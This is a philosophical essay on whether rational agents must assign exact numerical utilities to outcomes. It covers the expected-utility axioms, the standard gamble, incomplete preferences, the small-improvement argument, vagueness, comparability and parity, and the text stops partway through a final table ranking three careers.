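# Exact Numerical Utilities, Incomparable Outcomes and Ordinal Labels

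## What it means to give every outcome an exact utility

Decision theory studies how an agent, usually a person, ought to choose given its desires and beliefs. Its standard form is expected utility theory, which assigns each outcome a number called its utility. The value of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. According to the theory, a rational agent prefers the option with the highest average. Utilities are real numbers, so in principle an outcome could have a utility of exactly 0.75 rather than 0.7500001.

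Few people could report such numbers by introspection, so the theory has to explain where else they come from. The usual explanation comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. In a 1944 book they stated several conditions on an agent's preferences, and in the second edition, in 1947, they published a proof that any agent who meets them chooses as if maximising average utility, for some assignment of utilities to outcomes. This justification for the numbers therefore depends on the conditions. One of them is that the agent can compare any two options. Critics of this condition include von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves.

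### Outcomes, gambles and preferences

An outcome is a complete description of how things turn out for the agent after a choice. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, requires the description to settle everything that matters to anyone's well-being. "A holiday in Bangkok" is too coarse because it doesn't specify the weather or the company, but textbook examples use such phrases for brevity. A gamble, which many papers call a lottery, is an option that yields different outcomes with stated probabilities. A certain outcome counts as a gamble in which that outcome has a probability of 1. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities to be objective chances. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, many later theorists read them as the agent's degrees of belief.

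The formal theory starts from a single relation, "at least as preferred as". An agent prefers A to B when A is at least as preferred as B but not vice versa. The agent is indifferent when the relation holds in both directions, and has a preferential gap when it holds in neither. Preferences are complete when there are no gaps, so that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Gaps are easy to confuse with indifference, since the agent has no preference in either case, but only an indifferent agent has judged the options exactly equal.

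How strong an assumption completeness is depends on what a preference is. Some economists identify preferences with choices. On this view completeness holds automatically, because an agent facing two options will end up with one of them. Most philosophers instead take a preference to be a judgement that explains choice, which makes completeness a substantial assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of comparing a state of affairs in which two more people learn to read with one in which two more people live to sixty. An agent could certainly pick one if pressed, but it is much less clear whether the agent must already judge one to be better or both to be exactly as good as each other.

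### Why an order is not enough

Suppose for now that preferences are complete, and also transitive: if A is at least as preferred as B, and B as C, then A is at least as preferred as C. If there are finitely many options, we can score each option by counting the options, itself included, that it is at least as preferred as. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of holidays in Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam. If someone ranks them in that order, from best to worst, their scores are 3, 2 and 1. These scores are ordinal utilities, which represent only the order of the options, so 300, 2 and 1 would work just as well.

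Averaging ordinal utilities therefore makes no sense. Suppose one coin flip is between outcomes with ordinal utilities 2 and 4, and another is between outcomes with 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first flip seems better. Now relabel the top outcome from 5 to 10, which preserves the agent's preference order over the outcomes. The averages become 3 and 5, so the second flip now seems better. To evaluate gambles by averaging, we need to know how far apart the outcomes are as well as their order.

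### The standard gamble

The philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later von Neumann and Morgenstern, saw that an agent's preferences over gambles can determine the missing distances between utilities. The procedure is now called the standard gamble. We assign utility 0 to the worst outcome, Amsterdam, and 1 to the best, Cardiff. To find Bangkok's utility, we offer the agent a choice between Bangkok for certain and a gamble that yields either Cardiff or Amsterdam, and vary the odds.

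The textbook chapter *Utilities* pictures the gamble as a lottery with 100 tickets. Start with 50 tickets for Cardiff and 50 for Amsterdam. If the agent would rather have Bangkok, raise the number of Cardiff tickets and ask again; if the agent would rather have the gamble, lower it. Go on until the agent is indifferent. Say this happens at 75 tickets. A holiday in Bangkok is then exactly as good, in the agent's eyes, as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, and its utility is

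3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4.

Bangkok's utility is close to 1 if the agent would give it up only for a near-certain chance of Cardiff, and close to 0 if the agent would trade it for a slim chance of Cardiff, because Bangkok is then barely better to the agent than Amsterdam.

Once every outcome has a utility, we can calculate the expected utility of any gamble. A package that gives Cardiff with probability 0.4, Bangkok with probability 0.4 and Amsterdam with probability 0.2 has an expected utility of (0.4 × 1) + (0.4 × 0.75) + (0.2 × 0) = 0.7. Bangkok has a utility of 0.75, so the agent should choose a certain trip there over the package. This conclusion assumes that the agent evaluates gambles by their expected utility. That assumption needs an argument, which von Neumann and Morgenstern supplied.

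### The four axioms

The argument rests on four axioms about preferences over gambles:

1. Completeness: for any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
2. Transitivity: if G is at least as preferred as H, and H as K, then G is at least as preferred as K.
3. Continuity: if H lies between G and K in the agent's preferences, there is some probability at which the agent is indifferent between H and a gamble that yields G with that probability and K otherwise.
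4. Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged.

The easiest way to see what each axiom contributes is to follow the proof. With finitely many outcomes, completeness and transitivity put them in a single order, so there is a best and a worst. By independence, a higher chance of the best outcome is always better than a lower one. For example, if Cardiff is the best outcome and Amsterdam the worst, an 80% chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, is better than a 60% chance. Both gambles include a 60% chance of Cardiff and a 20% chance of Amsterdam, and they differ only in the remaining 20%, which yields Cardiff in the first and Amsterdam in the second. So if Bangkok ranks between the two cities, at most one probability of Cardiff makes the gamble exactly as good as Bangkok. By continuity there is at least one, or, as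 Demski puts it in an overview of the axioms, some probability "hits any point between two gambles".

Independence then does a second job. Take any gamble, with outcomes O₁, O₂ and so on, which have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. Replace each outcome by the gamble on best and worst that the agent finds exactly as good, with its matching probability u(O₁), u(O₂) and so on. Independence guarantees that the agent does not mind the replacement. What remains is a gamble with only two possible results, and the chance of the best one is

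p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + …

This sum is the expected utility. Since a higher chance of the best outcome is always better, the agent ranks the reduced gambles by this sum, and by transitivity it ranks the original gambles the same way. The averaging rule therefore follows from the axioms without a separate assumption about attitudes to risk, though anyone who rejects independence will think that axiom already assumes one.

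What completeness and continuity each contribute depends a little on how they are stated. In the form above, continuity already includes the claim that some odds make the agent exactly indifferent between the gamble and Bangkok. A weaker form requires only that the agent prefer the gamble when the best outcome is close enough to certain, and prefer Bangkok when the worst outcome is. Completeness is then needed to ensure that the agent can compare the two at intermediate odds. Without it, the agent might prefer Bangkok at 60 tickets and the gamble at 90, but have no settled attitude at any number in between.

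### What the numbers mean

The choice of 0 and 1 for the two ends was arbitrary. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok gets 4, which is again three quarters of the way up. To see that no other freedom remains, let u′ be any utility function whose averages match the same preferences. If the agent is indifferent between an outcome and a gamble with probability p of the best and 1 − p of the worst, then u′ of that outcome has to be

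u′(worst) + p × [u′(best) − u′(worst)].

Once the utilities at the two ends of the scale are set, all the others are determined. Any two utility functions for the same preferences are therefore related by u′ = a·u + b, where a is positive. The constant b moves the zero, and a changes the size of the unit.

This makes utility an interval scale, which carries more information than an ordinal scale and less than a ratio scale. An ordinal scale records only order. The finishing places in a race, for example, don't show whether the winner was ahead by a second or an hour. An interval scale also gives meaning to ratios of differences. In Celsius, the step from 10 to 20 degrees is twice the step from 20 to 25, and it is still twice as large in Fahrenheit (18 degrees against 9). But 20°C is not "twice as warm" as 10°C, since the same two temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. On a ratio scale,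 such as length, the zero is not arbitrary, so a plank twice as long as another in metres is also twice as long in feet.

The standard gamble shows that the gap in utility between Amsterdam and Bangkok is three quarters of the gap between Amsterdam and Cardiff, whatever scale is used. *Utilities* describes Bangkok, the middle option, as 75% as desirable as the best one, but that is true only on scales that start at zero, such as 0 to 1 or 0 to 8. On a scale from 1 to 5, Bangkok scores 4, which is 80% of the maximum. For similar reasons, the numbers can't be used to compare people. Two travellers can give identical answers throughout the procedure even if one would love to go to Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it least.

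Economists and philosophers also disagree about whether the distances measure how good the outcomes are. The economist John Harsanyi treated von Neumann-Morgenstern utility as a measure of well-being, but Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that the theorem doesn't justify this. Squaring the three utilities 0, 0.75 and 1 gives 0, 0.5625 and 1, which rank the holidays in the same order. Averages of the squared numbers no longer match the agent's choices among gambles, but it is unclear why a measure of well-being would have to match them. Perhaps Bangkok is only a little better than Amsterdam, and the agent demands a 75% chance of Cardiff out of caution. Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that ordinary talk of well-being was never definite enough to favor one way of measuring distances over another. Either way, the theorem alone guarantees only that the utilities summarize the agent's preferences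 over gambles.

*Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* (Easwaran 2014) contrasts two readings of decision theory that bear on what it would mean for an agent to lack exact utilities. On the orthodox reading, utilities are constructed mathematically from preferences. On an older and more naive reading, perhaps the dominant one from the 17th to the 19th century, utilities come first and determine what the agent should prefer. Someone who holds the older view can say that an undecided agent has exact utilities but has failed to work them out. This is harder to say on the orthodox reading, because if the agent lacks the preferences, there is nothing for a single exact number to summarise.

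### Complete preferences without real-valued utilities

An agent can have complete preferences, meaning that it can rank every pair of options, without having a real-valued utility for each option. This can happen when there are infinitely many options, and there are always infinitely many gambles because probabilities can vary continuously.

The classic counterexample is a lexicographic preference, which ranks options the way a dictionary orders words. *When No Price Is Right* (2022) formally states the rule that options are compared on the relevant features in order of priority, and the first feature on which they differ decides. Suppose an agent faces three possible outcomes: death, survival, and survival with an extra dollar. It always prefers the gamble with the higher chance of survival, however slight the difference, and considers the chance of the dollar only to break ties. These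 preferences are complete and transitive, and they satisfy independence.

These preferences violate continuity, though. If death has utility 0 and survival with the dollar has utility 1, the standard gamble can't assign a number to plain survival. The agent prefers plain survival to any gamble with some risk of death, but prefers the gamble once survival with the dollar is certain, so no probability makes the agent indifferent. The utility of plain survival would have to be less than 1 yet greater than every number less than 1, and no such real number exists.

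No assignment of real numbers can put this agent's gambles in the right order, even if the numbers don't have to be averages. For every chance of survival s above 0, one gamble offers s without the dollar and another offers s with it. The gamble with the dollar needs a higher number, so the two numbers mark the ends of an interval. The interval for a larger s lies entirely above the interval for a smaller one, so the intervals never overlap, and each contains a different fraction. But there are uncountably many values of s and only countably many fractions, so no such assignment can exist.

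Few people have preferences quite like these; almost everyone will cross a road for a small benefit. Fairly weak forms of continuity also exclude them, as McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas note of the same ordering on the points of a square in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021). Still, the example shows that an agent can have complete and precise preferences that must be represented by an ordered list of numbers for each gamble rather than a single number. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* (2009) proves a general theorem for utilities of this sort, and *When No Price Is Right* uses "nonstandard" numbers, a wider system than the reals.

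Easwaran gives a stranger example that leads to the same conclusion. Someone entering heaven may choose how good each of infinitely many days will be, on a scale of whole numbers. One sequence of days is better than another if it is higher on all but finitely many of them. Given any countable list of sequences, we can construct one that beats them all by making day n better than all of the first n days of the first n sequences on the list. But any set of real numbers with no highest member contains a countable list such that every number in the set is lower than some number on the list. So no real-valued utility can represent these judgements. The judgements leave many pairs of sequences unranked, but any complete ranking that kept them would have the same problem.

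### What order and probability settle on their own

Some choices between gambles require only a ranking of the outcomes. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) begins with two gambles on a fair coin. One pays $4 on heads and $2 on tails, and the other pays $1 on heads and $3 on tails. Each gamble's chances of paying at least a given amount are as follows.

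| Payoff | $4 on heads, $2 on tails | $1 on heads, $3 on tails |
|---|---|---|
| At least $1 | 1 | 1 |
| At least $2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| At least $3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| At least $4 | 1/2 | 0 |

The gamble that pays $4 or $2 is at least as likely as the other gamble to reach every level, and more likely to reach some. Francis and Gustafsson say that a gamble G stochastically dominates a gamble G′ if two conditions hold. First, for every final outcome X of either gamble, G is at least as likely as G′ to result in something at least as preferred as X. Second, for some final outcome Y, G is more likely than G′ to result in something at least as preferred as Y. They hold that rationality requires the agent to prefer the dominating gamble.

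The dominating gamble pays a dollar less than the other gamble if the coin lands tails. The principle is based on the idea that this should not matter, because an agent who cares about money has no reason to care whether a one-in-two chance of getting it comes from heads or from tails.

For an agent with ordinary utilities, dominance and expected utility never conflict. The difference in expected utility between the two gambles is

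½[u(4) − u(3)] + ½[u(2) − u(1)],

which is positive for any utility function that gives more money a higher number, whatever the distances. But the principle often gives no answer. Compare $2 for certain with a coin flip between $4 and $1. The certain $2 is more likely to reach the $2 level and the coin flip is more likely to reach the $4 level, so neither dominates. Here an expected utility maximiser has to know how much better $4 is than $2, relative to how much worse $1 is. The definition does have one further advantage, which is that it mentions only the relation "at least as preferred as" and so still makes sense when that relation has gaps.

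### Early doubts about completeness

In the 1953 edition of their book, the theory's founders, von Neumann and Morgenstern, call it "very dubious" whether an idealisation that treats the completeness axiom as valid is appropriate or even convenient (quoted by McCarthy and colleagues).

*Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) develops a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's that does not assume completeness. Aumann granted that all of the axioms are inaccurate as descriptions of real people, but he singled out completeness as "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint", that is, as a standard for how people ought to be. Some comparisons concern hypothetical situations that the agent will never face, and others are too complex for the agent to have an honest intuition about. He questioned whether rationality requires an answer in such cases.

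One of Aumann's examples applies to the standard gamble. Someone prefers a cup of cocoa to a gamble with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, but prefers the gamble when the chances are reversed. Evidently this person likes tea best and coffee least. If coffee has a utility of 0 and tea has a utility of 1, cocoa must have a utility between 0.25 and 0.75. The person declines to give a more precise break-even point. The procedure then gives a range, and further questions about the odds will not narrow it to a point unless the person makes up an answer.

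Opinion is divided on whether this is a defect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers hold that rationality constrains only the judgements an agent actually has, and does not require a judgement about every pair. Most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in adding that it should at least be possible to fill the gaps without breaking the other axioms. The cocoa drinker passes that test, as far as the example goes, because any break-even point strictly inside the range would work. McCarthy and colleagues describe the importance of allowing for incomplete preferences as "by now beyond dispute", but Francis and Gustafsson think it "far from clear" that such preferences are rationally permissible.

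## Incomparable outcomes and the small-improvement argument

Suppose someone could become either a lawyer earning $120,000 a year or a poet earning much less but doing work she would find far more fulfilling. After long thought, she prefers neither career. She might be indifferent, meaning that she values the two exactly equally, in which case the standard theory assigns them the same utility. The small-improvement argument is meant to show that she can lack a preference without being indifferent.

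### The argument

Suppose the law firm raises its offer by $1,000 a year and nothing else changes. Call the original law career L, the better-paid one L+ and the poetry career P. The argument has three premises:

1. She doesn't prefer L to P, and she doesn't prefer P to L.
2. She prefers L+ to L.
3. She doesn't prefer L+ to P.

If she were indifferent between L and P, transitivity would require her to prefer L+ to P, because she prefers L+ to L. She doesn't prefer L+ to P, so she is not indifferent between L and P but has a preferential gap between them. This argument does not assume completeness, which is the axiom in dispute.

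The same argument can be made about value instead of preference by replacing "she prefers" with "is better than". The conclusion is then that the two careers are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. The preference version is older. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007), Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, and Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. The philosopher Joseph Raz did much to make the value version famous. His 1986 example was a choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist.

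Raz also turned the argument into a general test. When neither of two options is better than the other, they are not equal in value if there is, or could be, a third option that is better than only one of them. Andersson and Herlitz recount in *Value Incommensurability* that Raz called this the "mark of incommensurability". The test detects that the usual comparisons fail but doesn't explain why, and philosophers who accept it still disagree about what it detects.

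The argument needs cases that fit its premises. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield describe one in which a flood threatens your mother, an avalanche threatens your father, and you can save only one of them. You have no preference about which, but then you remember that the government gives free grief counselling to the relatives of flood victims and not to those of avalanche victims. Saving your father with counselling is better than saving him without it, yet it would be odd to conclude that you must now save him. They add a trivial case, in which someone has no preference between bowling and a picnic, and still has none after learning that the tram to the picnic costs ten cents more.

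The third premise is plausible in such cases because the improvement has no bearing on what made the choice unsettled. The would-be lawyer wants more money, but she was stuck on how much money fulfilment is worth, and another $1,000 doesn't settle that. Tenenbaum (2024), in *The Hardness of the Practical Might*, gives a reason to expect this often. People pursue many loosely specified ends at once. Someone who plans dinner and a film may find that the only films showing run for four hours and finish as the restaurants close. A better print would improve the film, but it wouldn't help them decide whether to give up the film or the dinner. On this view, preferences are primarily about how well options serve a particular end, and nothing guarantees an overall ranking when ends compete.

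### Why single numbers cannot reproduce the pattern

Suppose that a function u gives each career a real number, and that she prefers one career to another exactly when its number is higher. She doesn't prefer L to P, so u(L) is not greater than u(P). She doesn't prefer P to L, so u(P) is not greater than u(L). Any two real numbers are either equal or unequal, so u(L) = u(P). But she prefers L+ to L, so

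u(L+) > u(L) = u(P),

and she should prefer L+ to P. This contradicts the third premise. The trouble has nothing to do with how finely we measure, because the real numbers themselves leave no room for a gap.

We could set a weaker requirement, that a preferred career always get a higher number. L = 1, P = 1.5 and L+ = 2 would meet it. But these numbers put poetry above the original law career, a preference she doesn't have, and L = 1, P = 3 and L+ = 2 would also meet the requirement. Someone who saw only the numbers couldn't tell which pairs of careers she has a preference between and which she finds incomparable.

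### Ignorance and undetected differences

Perhaps one career is better for her and she doesn't know which. The legal philosopher Donald Regan defended full comparability, the view that of any two sufficiently well specified items, either one is better or they are exactly equal in value. If he is right, each career might have an exact utility that she hasn't discovered. Since an outcome is by definition a complete description of how things turn out, her ignorance would have to be about how much the facts matter rather than about the facts themselves. Andersson and Herlitz doubt that ignorance explains typical hard comparisons, because studying the options further or asking experts doesn't help.

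Suppose she thinks poetry (P) is equally likely to be 10 units better or 10 units worse than L, and she is sure that L+ is 1 unit better than L. On average, P is then as good as L, and L+ is 1 unit better than P. If she treats her ignorance the way expected utility theory treats other uncertainty, she should prefer L+ to P. Ignorance can therefore explain her lack of a preference for L+ over P only if she hasn't done the calculation, or has no exact probabilities to put into it.

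She may also be unable to detect small differences. Suppose the careers have exact utilities, but she forms a preference only when two utilities differ by more than 1. Let L be 0, P be 0.6 and L+ be 1.1. She prefers L+ to L because they differ by 1.1. She has no preference between P and L, which differ by 0.6, or between L+ and P, which differ by 0.5. All three premises are then true, even though the careers have exact utilities.

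This explanation predicts, however, that two noticeable raises should always be enough to make her prefer L. If she gets a second raise that she also notices, producing L++, then L++ is more than 2 units above L. Poetry (P) is at most 1 unit above L, or she would have preferred it to L. So L++ is more than 1 unit above P, and she must prefer it. If she would still be torn after two $1,000 raises, no single threshold can explain it. A much wider threshold for unlike careers than for similar ones could fit the pattern, but the exact utilities would then do little to explain her choices, since a wide range of numbers for poetry would fit them equally well.

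A natural response to worries about small differences is to consider larger ones. *Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments* examines such variations and finds that they seem more promising than the original argument. If a $30,000 raise also left the would-be lawyer without a preference, she could hardly have overlooked the raise.

Johan Gustafsson and Nicolas Espinoza raised a different doubt in *Conflicting Reasons in the Small-Improvement Argument* (2010). They allow that there may be reasons to believe each premise, but argue that these reasons conflict and so don't support believing all the premises together. Their objection puts in doubt whether we have good grounds for calling the combination of all three attitudes rational, though an agent can obviously have them all at once. If the objection succeeds, it removes an argument against exact utilities but doesn't provide one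 for them.

### Vagueness

The most developed rival explanation is that "better" is vague, as "bald" and "tall" are. The philosopher John Broome has defended it since the 1990s. He holds one option fixed and varies the other. For example, we can hold the poetry career fixed and line up otherwise identical law careers by salary. The highest-paid law careers are definitely better than poetry, and the lowest-paid are definitely worse. Some careers in between are neither definitely better nor definitely worse.

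Broome distinguishes two accounts of this zone in his chapter in Andersson and Herlitz's volume. On one account, the careers in it are borderline cases of "better than poetry", much as some people are borderline cases of "bald". Broome calls this soft incommensurateness. On the other account, some careers in the zone are definitely neither better than poetry, nor worse, nor equally good. He calls this hard incommensurateness, and the small-improvement argument is meant to establish it.

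Broome analyses vagueness by considering all the acceptable ways of making a vague word precise. A statement is definitely true if it is true under all of them. In the career example, we can treat each way as a choice of exact break-even salary, at which law and poetry are equally good. Suppose any salary from $90,000 to $200,000 is acceptable. The table shows the results for a few of these salaries.

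| Break-even salary | L ($120,000) compared with poetry | L+ ($121,000) compared with poetry |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | better | better |
| $120,000 | equally good | better |
| $120,500 | worse | better |
| $121,000 | worse | equally good |
| $150,000 | worse | worse |

The small-improvement argument works only if L is neither better nor worse than poetry and L+ is not better than poetry. No row meets both conditions, and no other break-even salary would. So if Broome is right, the premises can't all be true, even though none is definitely false. They seem true because we mistake "L is not definitely better" for "L is definitely not better".

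Broome originally hoped to prove that hard incommensurateness is impossible, using what he called the collapsing principle. In our example, the principle implies that if it is definitely false that poetry is better than some law career, but not definitely false that the law career is better than poetry, then the law career is definitely better. If there were a hard zone, its upper edge should be blurred, because "better" is vague. A career on that edge would be definitely not worse than poetry and on the borderline of being better. But the principle implies that it would be definitely better, which contradicts its being on the borderline.

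Broome now accepts that the principle has exceptions. Luke Elson gave one by describing a traveller who prefers large countries to countries that aren't large, and otherwise doesn't care about size. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is a borderline case. For this traveller, Ireland is definitely not better than France, but it is indefinite whether France is better than Ireland. The principle then makes France definitely better than Ireland, which requires France to be definitely large. Comparing France with China in the same way makes France definitely not large. Broome replies that the example is contrived and that the principle may well hold in common cases.

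He also gives an argument that doesn't need the principle. As the salary rises through the middle zone, the case for calling the law career better than poetry seems to grow gradually stronger. Vagueness explains this, because a higher salary exceeds more of the acceptable break-even points. In a hard zone, by contrast, all the law careers have the same status, because each is definitely not better than poetry. This seems to me suggestive but not decisive, because a believer in hard gaps can say that careers in the zone still differ in how large a raise each would need to beat poetry.

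Vagueness supports exact utilities less than it may seem to. If Broome is right, it is definitely true that law is better than poetry, worse or equally good, so completeness still holds as a principle about value. But there is no salary at which the two careers are definitely equal, so no number is definitely the utility of poetry on a scale fixed by the law careers. There is only a range of acceptable numbers. On the view that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can know, poetry does have an exact utility, but no amount of reflection would reveal it.

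Some defenders of gaps deny that these are borderline cases. The philosopher Ruth Chang points out that we may settle a borderline case arbitrarily. If a man is borderline bald, nothing is wrong with deciding to call him bald. But someone torn between two careers who decides to call one "better" still seems to face the question of which is better. People who disagree about it seem to disagree about something substantive, not just about where to draw a line.

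### The case for full comparability

Other objections to gaps rely on gambles and series of trades, but the most systematic recent defence of comparability relies on the logic of ordinary language. In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) argue that every comparative expression obeys one principle. If two things can both be assessed for some quality, such as height or goodness, then one has at least as much of it as the other. Requiring that both can be assessed excludes nonsensical comparisons, such as whether the Eiffel Tower is taller than the square root of two. If the principle holds for "good", any two careers are comparable.

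Part of their evidence is that people reason as if it were true. "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, so Kyle's paper is better than Taylor's" sounds like a valid inference. If the two papers could be incomparable, the first half could be true and the second false. Inferences of this form don't sound valid for relations that do have gaps. My carburettor is not part of your computer, but nobody would infer that your computer is part of my carburettor.

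A defender of gaps might answer that anyone who says one paper is "not as good as" another takes for granted that the two are comparable. Dorr and colleagues test this by putting the comparison in a conditional. Someone who says "even if Ryan's Ferrari breaks down" still takes for granted that Ryan has a Ferrari. But "even if Taylor's paper is better than Kyle's, she will only get an A−" seems fine even when each paper is better in some ways, and it would be strange to object that the speaker had assumed the papers were comparable.

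Their more powerful argument starts from a principle they call Strong Monotonicity, which implies that anything good is better than anything that isn't. If the small-improvement argument works for our lawyer, it should work all along the salary scale. For any two law careers $1,000 apart, some poetry career, more or less successful as needed, should be incomparable with both. Some law careers are good and some are not, so somewhere on the scale a good career is just above one that is not good. The question is whether a poetry career incomparable with both of these is good.

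- If it is good, then by Strong Monotonicity it is better than the law career that is not good.
- If it is not good, then the good law career is better than it.

In both cases, the poetry career is comparable with one of the other two after all. The only way to keep both the principle and the gaps without contradiction is to say that all careers are good or that none are, which is absurd.

One response is to say that gaps disappear at the boundary between good careers and the rest. But law and poetry are hard to weigh there for the same reasons as anywhere else. The same reasoning would also remove gaps at the boundaries of "very good", "extremely good" and "one of the best", leaving little room for them. The other response is to reject Strong Monotonicity. Risberg and Carlsson (2024), in *In defense of value incomparability*, answer the arguments based on this principle and defend the possibility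 of incomparable values. Gustafsson had already rejected the principle for "good", on the grounds that it conflicts with incomparability when combined with other assumptions about value.

Rejecting the principle that a good career is better than one that isn't good is a real drawback, since the principle sounds obvious, but I think the drawback is smaller than it first appears. The principle is most compelling when one career is clearly good and the other clearly isn't. The argument applies it to careers on either side of the boundary, where a defender of gaps could say that a barely good career in poetry need not be better than a career in law that just misses being good. Dorr and colleagues would reply that the principle seems just as valid when stated in full generality, as in "any healthy person is healthier than anyone who isn't healthy".

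They also have to explain why the small-improvement argument persuades so many people. One of their explanations is vagueness, and they note that philosophers who describe incomparable options tend to hedge. Derek Parfit, for example, wrote that there are "no precise truths" about certain comparisons, as one would say of a borderline case. They answer Chang's point about arbitrary decisions with a series of ever-better careers that alternates between two kinds, where each career is hard to compare with the next. People are just as reluctant to say of any neighbouring pair that the later career is good and the earlier one isn't. But that reluctance can't be right for every pair, since the first career isn't good and the last one is. This pattern is typical of vagueness, and they see no difference between it and the reluctance to rank law and poetry.

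Another of their explanations is that we sometimes speak loosely. The chair of a hiring committee may say that two candidates have equally good CVs. This does not imply that one more term as a teaching assistant would have put one candidate ahead, because "equally good" covers a broad band in such contexts. When we first compare law with poetry, we may be speaking loosely, so that neither counts as better. When we compare L with L+, we speak strictly because we are attending to the small difference. On this explanation, each premise can be true in the context where we naturally assert it, but the premises are not all true in any single context.

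All of this concerns what is better, but the standard theory needs complete preferences. In a companion paper, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl draw further, controversial conclusions from comparability, and they concede that readers who find those conclusions unacceptable may treat them as more evidence against the principle. Even if the principle extends to "prefers", it gives only an ordering. An exact utility also requires the agent to have a definite break-even point in the standard gamble, but Dorr and colleagues rely on the vagueness of comparisons to explain away apparent gaps in comparability.

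### Incommensurability and parity

If the argument succeeds, we still have to say what relation holds between law and poetry. Raz used "incommensurable" and "incomparable" interchangeably, but many philosophers now separate them. In the narrower sense, two things are incommensurable when no common unit measures both. The term comes from Greek geometry, where the diagonal of a square is longer than its side, but no unit, however small, fits a whole number of times into both. Chang makes the same point about value in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 1997 collection on the subject: one act can be morally better than another without being better by 2.34 units.

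Incommensurability in this sense is compatible with completeness, since things without a common unit can still be ranked. It is also compatible with exact utilities, because the standard gamble doesn't need a prior unit for measuring money against fulfilment. If the agent could rank every gamble on the two careers, and her rankings satisfied the other axioms, we could construct a unit from those rankings. Incomparability prevents this because it leaves some options unranked.

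Chang adds that every comparison is made in some respect, which she calls its covering value. Law may be better than poetry for financial security and worse for fulfilment. Calling the careers incomparable means that they are incomparable with respect to a particular covering value, such as goodness as a career. This differs from a case in which the covering value doesn't apply at all, as tastiness doesn't apply to the number four or the colour blue.

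Chang accepts the small-improvement argument but not the conclusion that the options are incomparable. She says they are "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues for this by comparing the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and they work in such different fields that it would be a mistake to call them exactly equal. She then considers a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone plainly less creative than Mozart, each slightly less creative than the one before. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor. Chang finds it implausible that one small step up the series could turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so she concludes that Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

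Several philosophers have questioned this reasoning, and there is reason to be wary of its form. The claim that one small step can't make the difference also seems true of single hairs and baldness, but applying it enough times leads to a false conclusion. The dispute matters less for utilities than for the theory of value, though. If law and poetry are on a par, a small raise still won't make law better, so single real numbers can't represent how the careers compare, just as they can't if the careers are incomparable. Bales and colleagues assume that parity and incomparability can be treated alike.

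Wlodek Rabinowicz's account of parity analyses value in terms of the preferences it is rational to have. Law is better than poetry if rationality requires preferring it, and the two are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either. Two reasonable people could then make opposite choices, each with complete preferences and exact utilities, although neither career is better. So if the careers are on a par, their value does not settle which one a person should prefer, but her preferences need not have a gap.

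### Finite minds and the missing common scale

Bales and colleagues have a second argument for gaps, based on human limits rather than intuitions about particular cases. We can hold only so many things in mind and perform only so many computations in a lifetime. Our actions have infinitely many possible outcomes, so completeness seems to require preferences over infinitely many things. Keeping these preferences consistent would take enormous, perhaps infinite, computing power. A theory of rationality for finite agents shouldn't demand what they can't do, so it shouldn't demand completeness.

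They don't expect this to convince defenders of the standard theory, who have fair replies. A finite rule can cover infinitely many cases. "More money is better, other things equal" ranks every possible salary without anyone having to store each ranking. A defender can also say that the theory describes an ideal against which we measure our choices, as arithmetic does for our sums. I think the argument does show that nobody is at fault merely for having incomplete preferences. But the gaps it describes come from comparisons the agent has never made, whereas our would-be lawyer still has a gap after thinking about her two careers at length.

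Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, suggest why thinking may not help people compare outcomes. Most models of decision-making in economics and psychology assume that people measure everything they value on a common scale, such as utility or happiness. Walasek and Brown propose that no such scale exists. In their account, people compare options by covering values, which depend on their goals and circumstances, and there is no further value by which to compare the covering values themselves.

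Their main example is a university choosing between two candidates for a research and teaching post. One has an h-index (a measure based on citations) of 62 and a teaching rating of 4 out of 10, and the other has an h-index of 40 and a teaching rating of 7. If the h-index reflects only research value and the rating reflects only teaching value, there is no fact about whether a 22-point lead in h-index outweighs a 3-point lead in teaching rating. Trade-offs make sense between traits that serve the same value. If extraversion and conscientiousness both make someone a better teacher, a large advantage in one can make up for a small deficit in the other.

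Walasek and Brown argue that without a common scale, people have to rely on rankings and simple rules, such as choosing the better researcher and ignoring teaching. They connect this with the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting. When there are at least three options, no method of combining several rankings into one overall ranking can satisfy a short list of modest conditions. A single person faces the same difficulty if each of their values only ranks the options. Suppose our would-be lawyer also considers schoolteaching, and ranks the three careers as follows.

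| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Law | Teaching | Poetry |
| Fulfilment | Poetry | Law | Teaching |
| Security | Teaching | Poetry | Law |

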